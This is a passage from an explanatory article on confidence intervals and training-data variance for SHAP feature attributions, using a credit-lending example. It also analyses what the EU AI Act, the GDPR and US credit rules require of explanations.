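Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank health study, using an ensemble of ten boosted-tree models trained on bootstrap samples with different settings. The ensemble explained 62% of the variation in body mass index, compared with an average of 54% for the separate models. LOCO importance was high for leptin and other proteins with known links to body fat, both in the ensemble and when the separate models' scores were averaged. IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins related to insulin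 and fat mass, also stood out in the ensemble, but the error bars for their averaged scores largely overlapped zero. The true importances are unknown here, so the known biology supports the ensemble's results only indirectly. A test on 572 breast-cancer patients is a firmer check, because its 50 genes included ten known drivers of the disease and 40 whose values had been shuffled between patients. The known genes appeared earlier in the ensemble's ranking than in the ranking from averaged scores.

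These results concern accuracy, and an ensemble's SHAP values are still point estimates. If the members' attributions have equal variances and a correlation of ρ across training sets, the variance of the ensemble's attribution is

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\phi_j(f_{\text{ens}})\bigr)=\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\right)\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\phi_j(f_b)\bigr)$$

Adding models removes only the second term. In linear regression with few features, the average of many bootstrap fits is almost the same as the original fit, so the ensemble's attribution to debt in the correlated example would still have a standard error of about 0.45. Ensembles of trees can reduce the variance much more. In that case, the spread between the members overstates the ensemble's standard error.

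To measure what remains, the lender can bootstrap the whole ensemble, but 200 runs of a ten-model ensemble mean training 2,000 models. The infinitesimal jackknife is a cheaper method that *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) traces from averaged bootstrap estimates to random forests. It records how often each training case appears in each model's bootstrap sample, and estimates the variance from how strongly those counts vary with the models' predictions. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) extends it to other ensembles and describes corrections for its tendency to overestimate the variance. Since an ensemble's SHAP value is also an average over its members, the same formula can use attributions in place of predictions:

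$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\bigl(\phi_j(f_{\text{ens}})\bigr)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}_b\bigl(N_{ib},\,\phi_j(f_b)\bigr)^2$$

N<sub>ib</sub> is the number of times case i appears in the sample for model b, and the covariance is taken across the models. The lender would not need to train any models beyond the ensemble, but should first use a simulation with fresh training sets to check how accurate the formula is for SHAP values.

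## Can confidence intervals be given for the population rather than one model?

Retraining can't reveal a bias that all the retrained models share. Some statisticians therefore change the target quantity, which is the thing an attribution should estimate. They explain the true regression function instead of a trained model:

$$\mu_0(x)=E[\,Y\mid X=x\,]$$

If Y is 1 for applicants who default and 0 for the rest, μ<sub>0</sub>(x) is the actual default rate among people with features x. If we replace the model f in the SHAP formula with μ<sub>0</sub>, and the background rows with the whole population, the resulting SHAP value depends only on the population, so retraining the model can't change it. The lender doesn't know this value but can estimate it from data and calculate a confidence interval, as it could for the population's average income.

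Whitehouse and colleagues call this SHAP value, as a function of x, the SHAP curve. They derive confidence intervals for two global summaries of the curve, the mean squared and the mean absolute SHAP value.

### Why plugging in a fitted model fails

The obvious estimate, which averages one trained model's squared SHAP values over many people, can have a confidence interval that excludes the true value. Suppose a lender predicts a loss score, and debt is standardised, normally distributed and uncorrelated with the other features. Debt's true coefficient is 0.3, so its true mean squared attribution is 0.3² = 0.09. A penalty on large coefficients shrinks the fitted coefficient to 0.27. Over 20,000 new cases, the squared attributions average about 0.073, with an apparent standard error of 0.0007. The 95% interval runs from 0.0715 to 0.0743, far below 0.09.

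If the estimated attribution is the true one plus an error e, then

$$E[\hat\phi^2]=E[\phi^2]+2E[\phi e]+E[e^2]$$

In the example, the second term is −0.018 and the third is 0.0009. The second term is the problem because it is proportional to the error rather than its square. For the interval to be valid, this term must shrink faster than the interval's width, which is proportional to 1/√n for n cases. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that even a simple model of the correct form generally doesn't meet this condition, because its error shrinks only as fast as 1/√n. The error of a flexible model usually shrinks more slowly. More data can then make the coverage worse, because the interval narrows faster than its centre approaches the truth.

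The apparent standard error is also too small. It reflects which people the lender averaged over, but not the uncertainty in the coefficient.

### How a debiased estimator corrects the error

The outcomes of the new cases contain information about the model's error. If the model understates the effect of debt, people with high debt will tend to have higher scores than predicted, and people with low debt lower ones. The lender can multiply each prediction error (the actual score minus the predicted one) by 2 × 0.27 × debt. These products average 2 × 0.27 × 0.03 = 0.0162, and adding this average to 0.0729 gives 0.0891.

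The remaining error is 0.0009, the square of the error in the coefficient. The new standard error is about 0.004, more than five times the old one, because it includes the noise in the outcomes. The interval now runs from about 0.081 to 0.097 and contains 0.09. The new cases must be separate from the training data, because a flexible model's errors are smaller on its training cases than on new ones.

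For the mean squared SHAP value, Whitehouse and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of cases:

$$m=\hat\phi(X)^2+2\hat\phi(X)\bigl\{\psi(X,X';\hat\mu)-\hat\phi(X)\bigr\}+\hat\alpha(X')\bigl\{Y'-\hat\mu(X')\bigr\}$$

X is the person whose prediction SHAP explains, and X′ is a second person, with outcome Y′, who serves as the background row. The fitted model is μ̂, and ψ is the attribution calculated from that one background row. The second term corrects errors in φ̂ when the lender estimates the SHAP curve separately from the model. The third term multiplies the second person's prediction error by a weight α̂, which the lender must also estimate. In the example, this weight was 2 × 0.27 × debt. The estimator averages m over all pairs of people, with each person taking both roles.

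Statisticians call such an estimator debiased. Small errors in φ̂, μ̂ and α̂ affect it only through their squares and products, a property called Neyman orthogonality.

### Earlier intervals for explained variance

The first population intervals for Shapley values were for a simpler quantity, the R² of a linear regression, which is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. In *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) divided this R² among the features. Every R² in the Shapley formula is a function of correlations, so they could derive the standard errors directly from the known behaviour of sample correlations. Their main assumption is that the data follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, or one from a somewhat broader class.

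In simulations with three features, these 95% intervals had coverage above 85% at every sample size of ten or more. When no feature was related to the outcome, they contained the true value of zero nearly every time in two of the three studies, while bootstrap intervals never did. R² can't fall when a regression gains a feature, so every bootstrap estimate was positive. An interval made from the middle 95% of bootstrap values has the same weakness for mean absolute SHAP values, which can't be negative either.

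*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) extended population intervals to flexible models. The method divides the best achievable predictive performance among the features, and limits computation by sampling a number of feature subsets proportional to the number of cases. When it was used to study predictions of deaths in hospital, different learning algorithms gave similar importance estimates, as one would hope if the importance being estimated is a property of the population.

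Whitehouse and colleagues explain why this measure doesn't need their correction. The target is the performance of the best possible predictor, and near a maximum, a small error in the predictor has almost no effect on performance. With a coefficient of 0.27, the lender's model explains 0.0891 of the variance in scores, the same as the earlier corrected value. This is 0.0009 below the best possible predictor's 0.09. That difference is the model's excess risk, which also governs the importance errors in Paillard and colleagues' analysis. The measure shows how much a feature helps predict the outcome, but it can't supply a mean SHAP value or an attribution for one applicant.

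### The mean absolute value needs smoothing

The mean absolute SHAP value is harder to correct than the mean squared value because the correction uses the slope of the summary, and the slope of the absolute value jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Many people may have attributions at or near zero, since a feature can be irrelevant for part of the population.

Whitehouse and colleagues replace the absolute value with a smooth approximation:

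$$|\phi|\;\approx\;|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so large attributions hardly change and small ones shrink. With β = 10, an attribution of 0.5 counts as almost exactly 0.5, but one of 0.05 counts as 0.023. A larger β reduces this distortion but makes the curve bend more sharply at zero, which magnifies errors in the estimated attributions. The theorem therefore requires β to grow with the sample size, but more slowly than √n.

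Smoothing also makes the accuracy requirement stricter. For the mean squared value, the error in the estimated SHAP curve must shrink faster than n<sup>−1/4</sup>, which means more than halving each time the sample grows sixteenfold. For the mean absolute value, the most popular measure of global importance, the required rate depends on how many attributions are close to zero. If they don't cluster there, apart from exact zeros, the error must shrink faster than n<sup>−3/8</sup>, which means more than halving each time the sample grows roughly sixfold.

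### What the theorems assume

The intervals require that every combination of features SHAP creates can occur in the population. A model can give a prediction for an impossible combination, but such a combination has no actual default rate to estimate. Marginal SHAP values therefore cannot explain the population in some cases where they can easily explain a model.

Rare combinations cause a milder version of the problem. The weights α̂ depend on how common a combination would be if two groups of features were independent, divided by how common it actually is. Whitehouse and colleagues make what they call a mild assumption, that this ratio raised to a power slightly above two has a finite average. But for two jointly normal features, the average becomes infinite once their correlation reaches 0.5. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the lender whose debt and repayment features had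 a correlation of 0.95. Limits on the features' ranges can make the average finite, but a few cases may still receive very large weights.

If a feature has no effect on anyone, the estimator's variance falls to zero and the normal approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues handle this case by setting a minimum variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary.

### Do flexible models converge fast enough?

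Flexible models may not reach the convergence rates these theorems require. For a general function with s derivatives and d features, the fastest possible rate is n<sup>−s/(2s+d)</sup>, which is faster than n<sup>−1/4</sup> only if s is more than half of d. With 20 features, the probability of default would need more than ten derivatives. If it jumps at some level of debt, it fails this condition because it isn't differentiable there.

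Real relationships may be simpler than this worst case. If the default rate is the sum of the effects of single features and a few pairs of features, a model with that structure can learn it from much less data. Whitehouse and colleagues give a method for learning the SHAP curve directly, and prove that its error can shrink nearly as fast as 1/√n for some classes of smooth functions. Their proof assumes that the true curve belongs to the chosen class, which a lender can't confirm.

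Part of the error left after the correction is the product of the errors in μ̂ and α̂, so a very accurate α̂ can also make up for a model that improves slowly with more data. It can't make up for a poor estimate of the SHAP curve, which has its own required rate of convergence.

The simulation in the same paper measures errors in the SHAP curve but doesn't report interval coverage, so it doesn't settle the question. It used five normally distributed features and neural networks trained on 500 to 20,000 cases. As the number of cases grew, the mean squared error of the learned curve fell from 0.681 to 0.141 with the correction and all the data used for both training steps. It fell from 1.745 to 0.288 without the correction and with the data split between the steps. The corrected method was more accurate, but this comparison also includes the benefit of using all the data for both steps.

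The corrected method's root mean squared error fell by a factor of 2.2 as the sample grew fortyfold. An error proportional to n<sup>−1/4</sup> would have fallen by a factor of 2.5, and one proportional to n<sup>−3/8</sup> by a factor of 4. Six random seeds and one range of sample sizes can't establish a long-run rate, but these results give the objection some support. The method also assumed normally distributed features when estimating the density ratios, which was correct in this simulation but often wouldn't be for a lender's data. Before relying on the intervals, an analyst should check their coverage on simulated data that resemble the real data and have a known regression function.

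### Conditional importance

The method of Whitehouse and colleagues applies to marginal SHAP values. In September, Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, proposed intervals for a conditional measure. The value of a set of features in this measure is how well they allow someone to guess the model's prediction:

$$V(S)=-E\bigl[(f(X)-E[f(X)\mid X_S])^2\bigr]$$

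The Shapley formula divides the total improvement, which equals the variance of the predictions, among the features. To estimate a conditional average, the method simulates the missing features several times and averages the predictions. Squaring the error of this average would add the simulation noise to the result. Gnasso instead splits the simulated values into two halves and multiplies the errors calculated from each. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, it cancels on average.

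Gnasso treats the prediction function as fixed and describes the result as a statement about the model. The calculation doesn't use the outcomes Y, so it can't correct the model's errors. For the lender whose coefficient shrank to 0.27, the calculation would give an interval around 0.073, not 0.09. The interval covers uncertainty about the population of people, but not variation from retraining.

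With 500 cases and five independent features, the 95% intervals covered the true values 91% to 96% of the time. Correlation between features reduced coverage sharply. The table shows the results for a feature with a correlation of 0.9 with another.

| Cases | Reported standard error | Actual standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 62% |
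| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 46% |

Gnasso attributes the poor coverage to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions for features that nearly duplicate each other. A simpler explanation is the random orderings in the Shapley calculation. In this simulation, the feature's contribution is 8.41 when it comes before its near-duplicate and 0.76 when it comes after. The method processes the data in three parts and uses 30 random orderings. If all the cases in a part share the same 30, the result depends on only 90 orderings, however many cases there are. Chance imbalance in how often the feature comes first would then add variation with a standard deviation of about 0.40, which the reported standard error leaves out.

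If we add this to the reported errors, the predicted coverage is 75%, 64% and 51%, close to the figures in the table. The missing variance would then be explainer variance, which more cases wouldn't reduce. With five features, the calculation could use every coalition. Gnasso recommends reporting a joint importance for such pairs or estimating the variance with a bootstrap. The bootstrap would also help here if every run drew new orderings.

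Conditional SHAP values can be nonzero for a feature the model doesn't use, so a conditional interval that excludes zero doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In another of the paper's simulations, the model didn't use a feature that had a correlation of 0.8 with one it did use. The conditional interval for the unused feature excluded zero in all 60 runs, while a marginal interval did so in 5% of them.

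### Intervals for one applicant

One applicant's attribution is harder to estimate than a global average because it depends mostly on people like her, not on every case. Whitehouse and colleagues describe how *Shapley Curves* (2024), by Ratmir Miftachov and colleagues, approaches this problem with kernel smoothing, which estimates the outcome at one point by averaging nearby cases and giving the closest ones the most weight. The method gives confidence intervals for a single person's population SHAP value, but they narrow more slowly than 1/√n as the sample size n grows. It also requires a smooth SHAP curve, and either a separate regression for every subset of features or known conditional distributions.

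In kernel smoothing, the error for a function with two derivatives usually shrinks like n<sup>−2/(4+d)</sup>, where n is the sample size and d is the number of features. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with four features and 4,096 times as much with 20. An interval for one applicant could therefore be valid and still too wide to show whether her debt raised or lowered her risk.

Another approach estimates a smoother target instead, so that the estimate converges faster. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, study which patient characteristics change the effect of a treatment. They replace each person's Shapley value with a weighted sum over similar people and construct a confidence set for the whole smoothed curve, which lets them test whether a characteristic matters for anyone.

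Recovering the original curve from the smoothed one is possible in principle, but it magnifies small errors. If the true attributions alternate between +10 and −10 among similar people, the smoothed value is close to zero for all of them. A reader could therefore learn little about any one person's attribution from a narrow band around the smoothed curve.

### Standard errors for a surrogate model

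A table of SHAP results can contain standard errors and p-values that don't measure variation across training datasets. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a trained model and selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. It then fits a linear regression to the model's predictions, not to the actual outcomes, and reports the coefficients with standard errors. This regression is a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original.

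These standard errors measure how much the surrogate's coefficients would vary with another sample of people to explain, while the trained model stays the same. Kim and colleagues also keep the model fixed when they use a bootstrap to check the coefficients' stability. A lender with 200 training cases could explain its model's predictions for a million people and get tiny standard errors, even if retraining would reverse the coefficients' signs. The intervals also take the selected features as given, so they omit the uncertainty from selecting them.

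The 95% intervals covered the surrogate's full-sample coefficients at least 97% of the time on six of seven datasets, and 75% on California Housing. Coverage can be high even when the surrogate resembles the model poorly. On data from a power plant, coverage was 99%, but the surrogate explained only 7% of the variation in the model's predictions. Kim and colleagues report this share, which they call fidelity, beside the coefficients so readers can see when the linear summary is poor.

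### Comparing the methods

The table includes the bootstrap and Gaussian process methods for comparison. "Sampling of training cases" includes the uncertainty it causes in the fitted model, while "sampling of explained cases" leaves the model fixed.

| Method | Target quantity | Uncertainty covered | Scope | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap with full retraining | Average attribution over possible training sets | Sampling of training cases, plus training seeds if they vary | Local or global | Resampled data behave like new samples |
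| GP-SHAP | Attribution for the unknown prediction function | Posterior uncertainty given the observed data | Local or global | The prior is reasonable |
| Fryer and colleagues | Feature's share of R² in the population's linear regression | Sampling of training cases | Global | Elliptical or similar distribution |
| Williamson and Feng | Feature's share of the best achievable predictive performance | Sampling of training cases | Global | Fitted models approach the best predictors fast enough |
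| Whitehouse and colleagues | Mean squared or mean absolute SHAP value of the true regression function | Sampling of training cases | Global | Fast convergence, and no impossible or very rare feature combinations |
| Miftachov and colleagues | One person's SHAP value under the true regression function | Sampling of training cases | Local | Smooth SHAP curve |
| Morzywołek and colleagues | Smoothed curve of Shapley values for a treatment effect | Sampling of training cases | Local curve with a global test | Fast convergence, and both treatment options possible for every kind of patient |
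| Gnasso | Conditional importance in one prediction function | Sampling of explained cases | Global | Accurate conditional distributions of the features |
| Kim and colleagues | Coefficient in a linear surrogate for one trained model | Sampling of explained cases | Global | Trained model and selected features are fixed |

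## What does the law on high-risk AI require of an explanation?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as scoring people's credit. Other systems are high-risk because they belong to products that need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices. The Act's provisions on documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and explanation don't name SHAP or any other explanation method. They don't explicitly require a variance, a standard error or a confidence interval either, so anyone who thinks the Act requires one has to infer it from more general wording.

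The duties fall on providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions of both. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A lender that buys a credit model is a deployer, and one that builds a model for its own use is both.

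| Provision | Who owes the duty | To whom | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and certification bodies | Technical documentation |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions, and output that the deployer can interpret |
| Article 14 | Provider | Deployer's staff who oversee the system | Ability to understand and override the system |
| Article 15 | Provider | No particular person | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
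| Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | Explanation of the decision |

### Documentation and instructions

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up documentation that lets the authorities check whether the system complies with the Act. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must include, such as the system's general logic, the origin of the training data and "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" covers input features such as income and debt, a provider could describe their relevance by ranking them by mean absolute SHAP value. The list does not require the provider to report whether training on a different sample would have changed the ranking.

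The documentation must also describe testing, including the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems. One of those requirements is that deployers can interpret the output. This arguably implies that a provider relying on SHAP for this purpose has to document how it tested the SHAP values. The provider would still choose the test, and could choose one that involves no retraining, such as rerunning exact TreeSHAP on the same model.

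Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the level of accuracy the deployer can expect and, "where applicable", describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This last item is the closest the article comes to addressing the reliability of explanations. A provider that includes a SHAP display would have to describe it, and a complete description would arguably include how unstable the values are. A provider whose system has no such display seems to have nothing to describe under this item.

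The instructions must also cover the system's "limitations of performance". The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the provider's instructions and sales materials help define that purpose. Unstable attributions therefore don't limit the performance of a model sold only as a predictor of default, but they may if the provider advertises that the model gives applicants the reasons for their scores.

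The Act covers retraining only indirectly, as one possible change to an existing system. A provider that plans changes in advance must describe them, along with the changes in performance, in both the documentation and the instructions. A vendor that retrains its credit model every three months could show that accuracy stays at 80%, but it would not have to state in either one whether the main reason for refusing a particular applicant would change from debt to repayments between versions.

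### Human oversight and accuracy

Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the deployer's staff must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting the output, and it sets no standard of accuracy for them.

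The effect of these rules depends on whether a SHAP value is an output. The Act's definition of an AI system leaves the list of outputs open, giving predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples. If the system displays SHAP values next to the credit score, they could count as output, and staff would have to be able to interpret them correctly and avoid trusting them too much. If an analyst calculates them separately, they look more like an interpretation tool. The case for telling a loan officer that an attribution of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.45 is stronger if SHAP values are outputs, although whether she needs that figure depends on what she uses the attribution for.

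Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. This requirement applies to one system over time, and doesn't cover other models the provider might have trained on different samples. Two equally accurate models could therefore both comply even if one gives an applicant's debt a positive attribution and the other a negative one.

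Article 15 requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy, but not a margin of error. If a model is right in 70% of 1,000 test cases, the provider can apparently declare 70% without mentioning the standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. It would be strange if the Act required more statistical detail for explanations, which it barely regulates, than for accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness rules, which makes Article 15 a weak basis for a standard for explanations.

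### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation from the deployer. A loan applicant can use it if the lender based its decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover Annex III systems for critical infrastructure. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because of Annex I, so a patient usually can't use it to ask about an AI medical device.

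Recital 171 of the Act, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights (DATUREX's reprint). BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that consumers must be able to challenge decisions effectively. A false explanation would be a poor basis for a challenge, so it is reasonable to infer that the explanation must be accurate. A requirement that it stay the same when the model is retrained would need a further inference, because an explanation can accurately describe the model the lender used and still change with the next one.

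SHAP values can supply only part of what Article 86 requires. A lender may combine the credit score with a cutoff, a minimum income and a loan officer's judgment, and all of these could be main elements of the decision. SHAP values explain only the score, and they explain its difference from an average prediction, not from the cutoff. In the worked example, the average predicted risk was 30%. A lender that refuses anyone above 25% would refuse an applicant of exactly average risk, even though that applicant's SHAP values sum to zero.

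### When do the duties apply?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 113 of the Act to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 13, 14 and 15.

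Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended Article 113 doesn't postpone it, so the Act's general application date still applies. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives that date as 2 August 2026. On a plain reading of the timetable, a declined applicant already has the right in Article 86.

This is not certain, because Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

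The second obstacle is Article 111(2), which the omnibus regulation also amended. If a system was already on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start to apply, the whole Act binds its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every credit model in use today was in service before December 2027, so a literal reading would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to until then. A court might read the exception more narrowly, because the regulation's recitals justify it as giving providers more time and sparing them new certification, which has little to do with an individual's right to an explanation.

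The exception could also last well beyond 2027. A private lender can keep an old system outside the high-risk rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly, and the Act doesn't specify whether retraining the same type of model on new applicants is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Standards and guidelines

The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. European standardisation bodies are writing harmonised standards for the Act, and a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described these standards as still to come. Without them, Annex IV requires the provider to describe its own solutions for meeting the requirements. A standard could specify in far more detail than the Act how to test an explanation,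 and whether the test should include retraining.

The Commission can also fill gaps with guidelines. The amended Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on documentation, transparency, oversight and accuracy. Article 96 sets no deadline for these guidelines and doesn't list Article 86 as a subject for guidelines.

The guidelines on "transparency" concern a different part of the Act, Article 50, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes and other AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* answers questions about these guidelines. Article 50 does not address how a deployer should interpret a credit score. Draft guidance on high-risk systems, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* discusses, covers which systems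 count as high-risk.

### Credit refusals under the GDPR and US law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives declined applicants in Europe a right to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) questioned how much it adds. Article 86 may matter most when a human makes the final decision with the help of a score.

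The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every computational step wouldn't be enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

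The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. SHAP values don't show this. In the worked example, the applicant's income had a SHAP value of 12.5 points and her debt 17.5. But a normal income would lower her predicted risk by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, and normal debt would lower it by 40, to 20%. With a cutoff of 25%, only the change in debt would get her the loan. Both calculations change the inputs to one model, and the judgment doesn't require the company to consider how a retrained model would have treated her.

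In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle declined applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. According to the rule's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

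The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons from a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. The lender can pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. Apart from the sign, these gaps are the scorecard's marginal SHAP values, computed with two different sets of background data. The commentary accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. The rules therefore let lenders choose the comparison group, which can change the main reason, and don't require them to check how stable that reason is under retraining.

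The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in a 2022 circular that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to understand. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons is in the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

### Do explanations have to be stable?

Some researchers read a stability requirement into the AI Act. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) translates the Act's provisions into properties that an explanation should have, and classes stability as mandatory under Article 86, Articles 13 and 14, and Article 11 with Annex IV. These provisions don't explicitly require stability. The classification is the researchers' interpretation, which one of them, a legal expert, based on the Act's text, its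 aims and existing commentary.

They then scored ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property. SHAP received a 4 for stability, the highest score any method received on that property. ChatGPT produced the first scores, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They caution that the scores are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and don't prove legal compliance.

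SHAP's stability score of 4 doesn't measure stability under retraining. Sovrano and colleagues define stability as giving similar explanations for similar cases, or after small changes to the input. But they justify SHAP's score by saying that its attributions are usually stable "for a fixed model and input", which describes agreement when SHAP is rerun. LIME received a 1 partly because its random sampling makes its results vary between reruns. The scores therefore mix at least two kinds of stability, and neither involves drawing a new training set.

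The difference could affect the ranking. For Article 86, Sovrano and colleagues divide each score by 5 and average three categories. SHAP has the highest total, 0.80, with 1.0 for faithfulness to the model, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity. Within robustness, stability has twice the weight of resistance to deliberate manipulation. If SHAP's stability score were 1 out of 5, its total would fall to 0.67, just behind the 0.68 of Anchors, a method that explains predictions with short rules. The other methods might also lose points if retraining counted, so this calculation doesn't give a corrected ranking. The ranking stayed the same when the paper's sensitivity check changed the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2, but the check didn't change the property scores.

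*How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) looks beyond the AI Act to data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company managers. It concludes that current explanation methods don't fully meet the requirements it derives from these areas of law, and singles out correctness and confidence estimates as weaknesses. This supports reporting uncertainty more strongly than the text of the AI Act does. But a confidence estimate could cover only the error from SHAP's sampling, so the paper's conclusion doesn't by itself establish a duty to report variance over training datasets.

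## Does an explanation of one fixed model need a variance?

A lender could argue that its explanation needs no variance because it used a single trained model to reject the applicant, and nothing about that model is random after training. With exact TreeSHAP and a fixed background, the 17.5 points attributed to debt in the worked example are as certain as the predicted risk of 60%. A standard error of 5 points would describe variation across models the lender never used, and might wrongly suggest that the lender doesn't know how its own model works. The applicant asked about this decision, and the EU Court of Justice likewise referred to what the company "actually applied".

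The argument is correct about training-data variance, but only if the SHAP values are calculated exactly. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP for Alice on the same model, her savings, checking account and credit history replaced the original top three features. More computation can fix this instability between runs without retraining the model.

The case for a training-data variance depends on what people use an attribution for besides describing the model. Many readers take it as a statement about the world. "High debt added 17.5 points to your score" describes only the model, but a reader may conclude from it that high debt makes people default, which another sample of borrowers might not support. Careful wording helps, but a loan officer who sees a long bar labelled "debt" may still draw that conclusion.

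Unstable attributions may also show that the lender's choice of model was arbitrary, but they are a poor test of whether the decision was arbitrary, which is what mainly harms an applicant. In the example with correlated features, one model gave most of the attribution to debt and an equally accurate one gave most of it to repayments, yet both gave the applicant the same score, so she would have been refused either way. Another applicant, close to the cutoff, might be accepted by one model and refused by the next even though debt ranked first in both. A lender that wants to know whether a refusal was arbitrary should retrain the model and count how often the decision changes.

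The argument from human oversight is stronger. Suppose a loan officer sees that high repayments lowered an applicant's predicted loss. She may suspect a data error or decide that the model has found a pattern she hadn't noticed. The cause could also be chance, since debt or repayments got the wrong sign in nearly one in five training sets in the correlated example. She is unlikely to consider this if the screen shows only a single number. But she doesn't need a variance to find out how the prediction changes when she corrects a wrong debt figure, because she can rerun the model.

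### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues describe marginal SHAP values as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data". For example, when they trained a mortality model without body mass index, that feature had a nonzero SHAP value only under the conditional method.

Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Janzing and colleagues favoured marginal values, but Sarpong and Commey note that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional ones for risk management, because marginal values can be implausibly large when features are highly correlated. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends marginal values in court and conditional ones in a hospital. It also disputes the labels "true to the model" and "true to the data", arguing that conditional values are both. It splits each conditional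 value into a direct effect and an indirect effect through related features.

The choice can greatly change the training-data variance. For the applicant who was two standard deviations above the mean on both debt and repayments, the marginal attribution to debt was 2β<sub>1</sub>, where β<sub>1</sub> is the coefficient of debt and β<sub>2</sub> that of repayments. If the features are normally distributed with a known correlation of 0.95, the conditional attribution is

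$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=1.05\,\beta_1+0.95\,\beta_2$$

Both versions average 0.6 across training sets, but the standard error falls from 0.45 to about 0.08 for the conditional attribution, because it is close to the sum of the two coefficients, which the data determine well. But the applicant can no longer tell which of the two features the model relied on.

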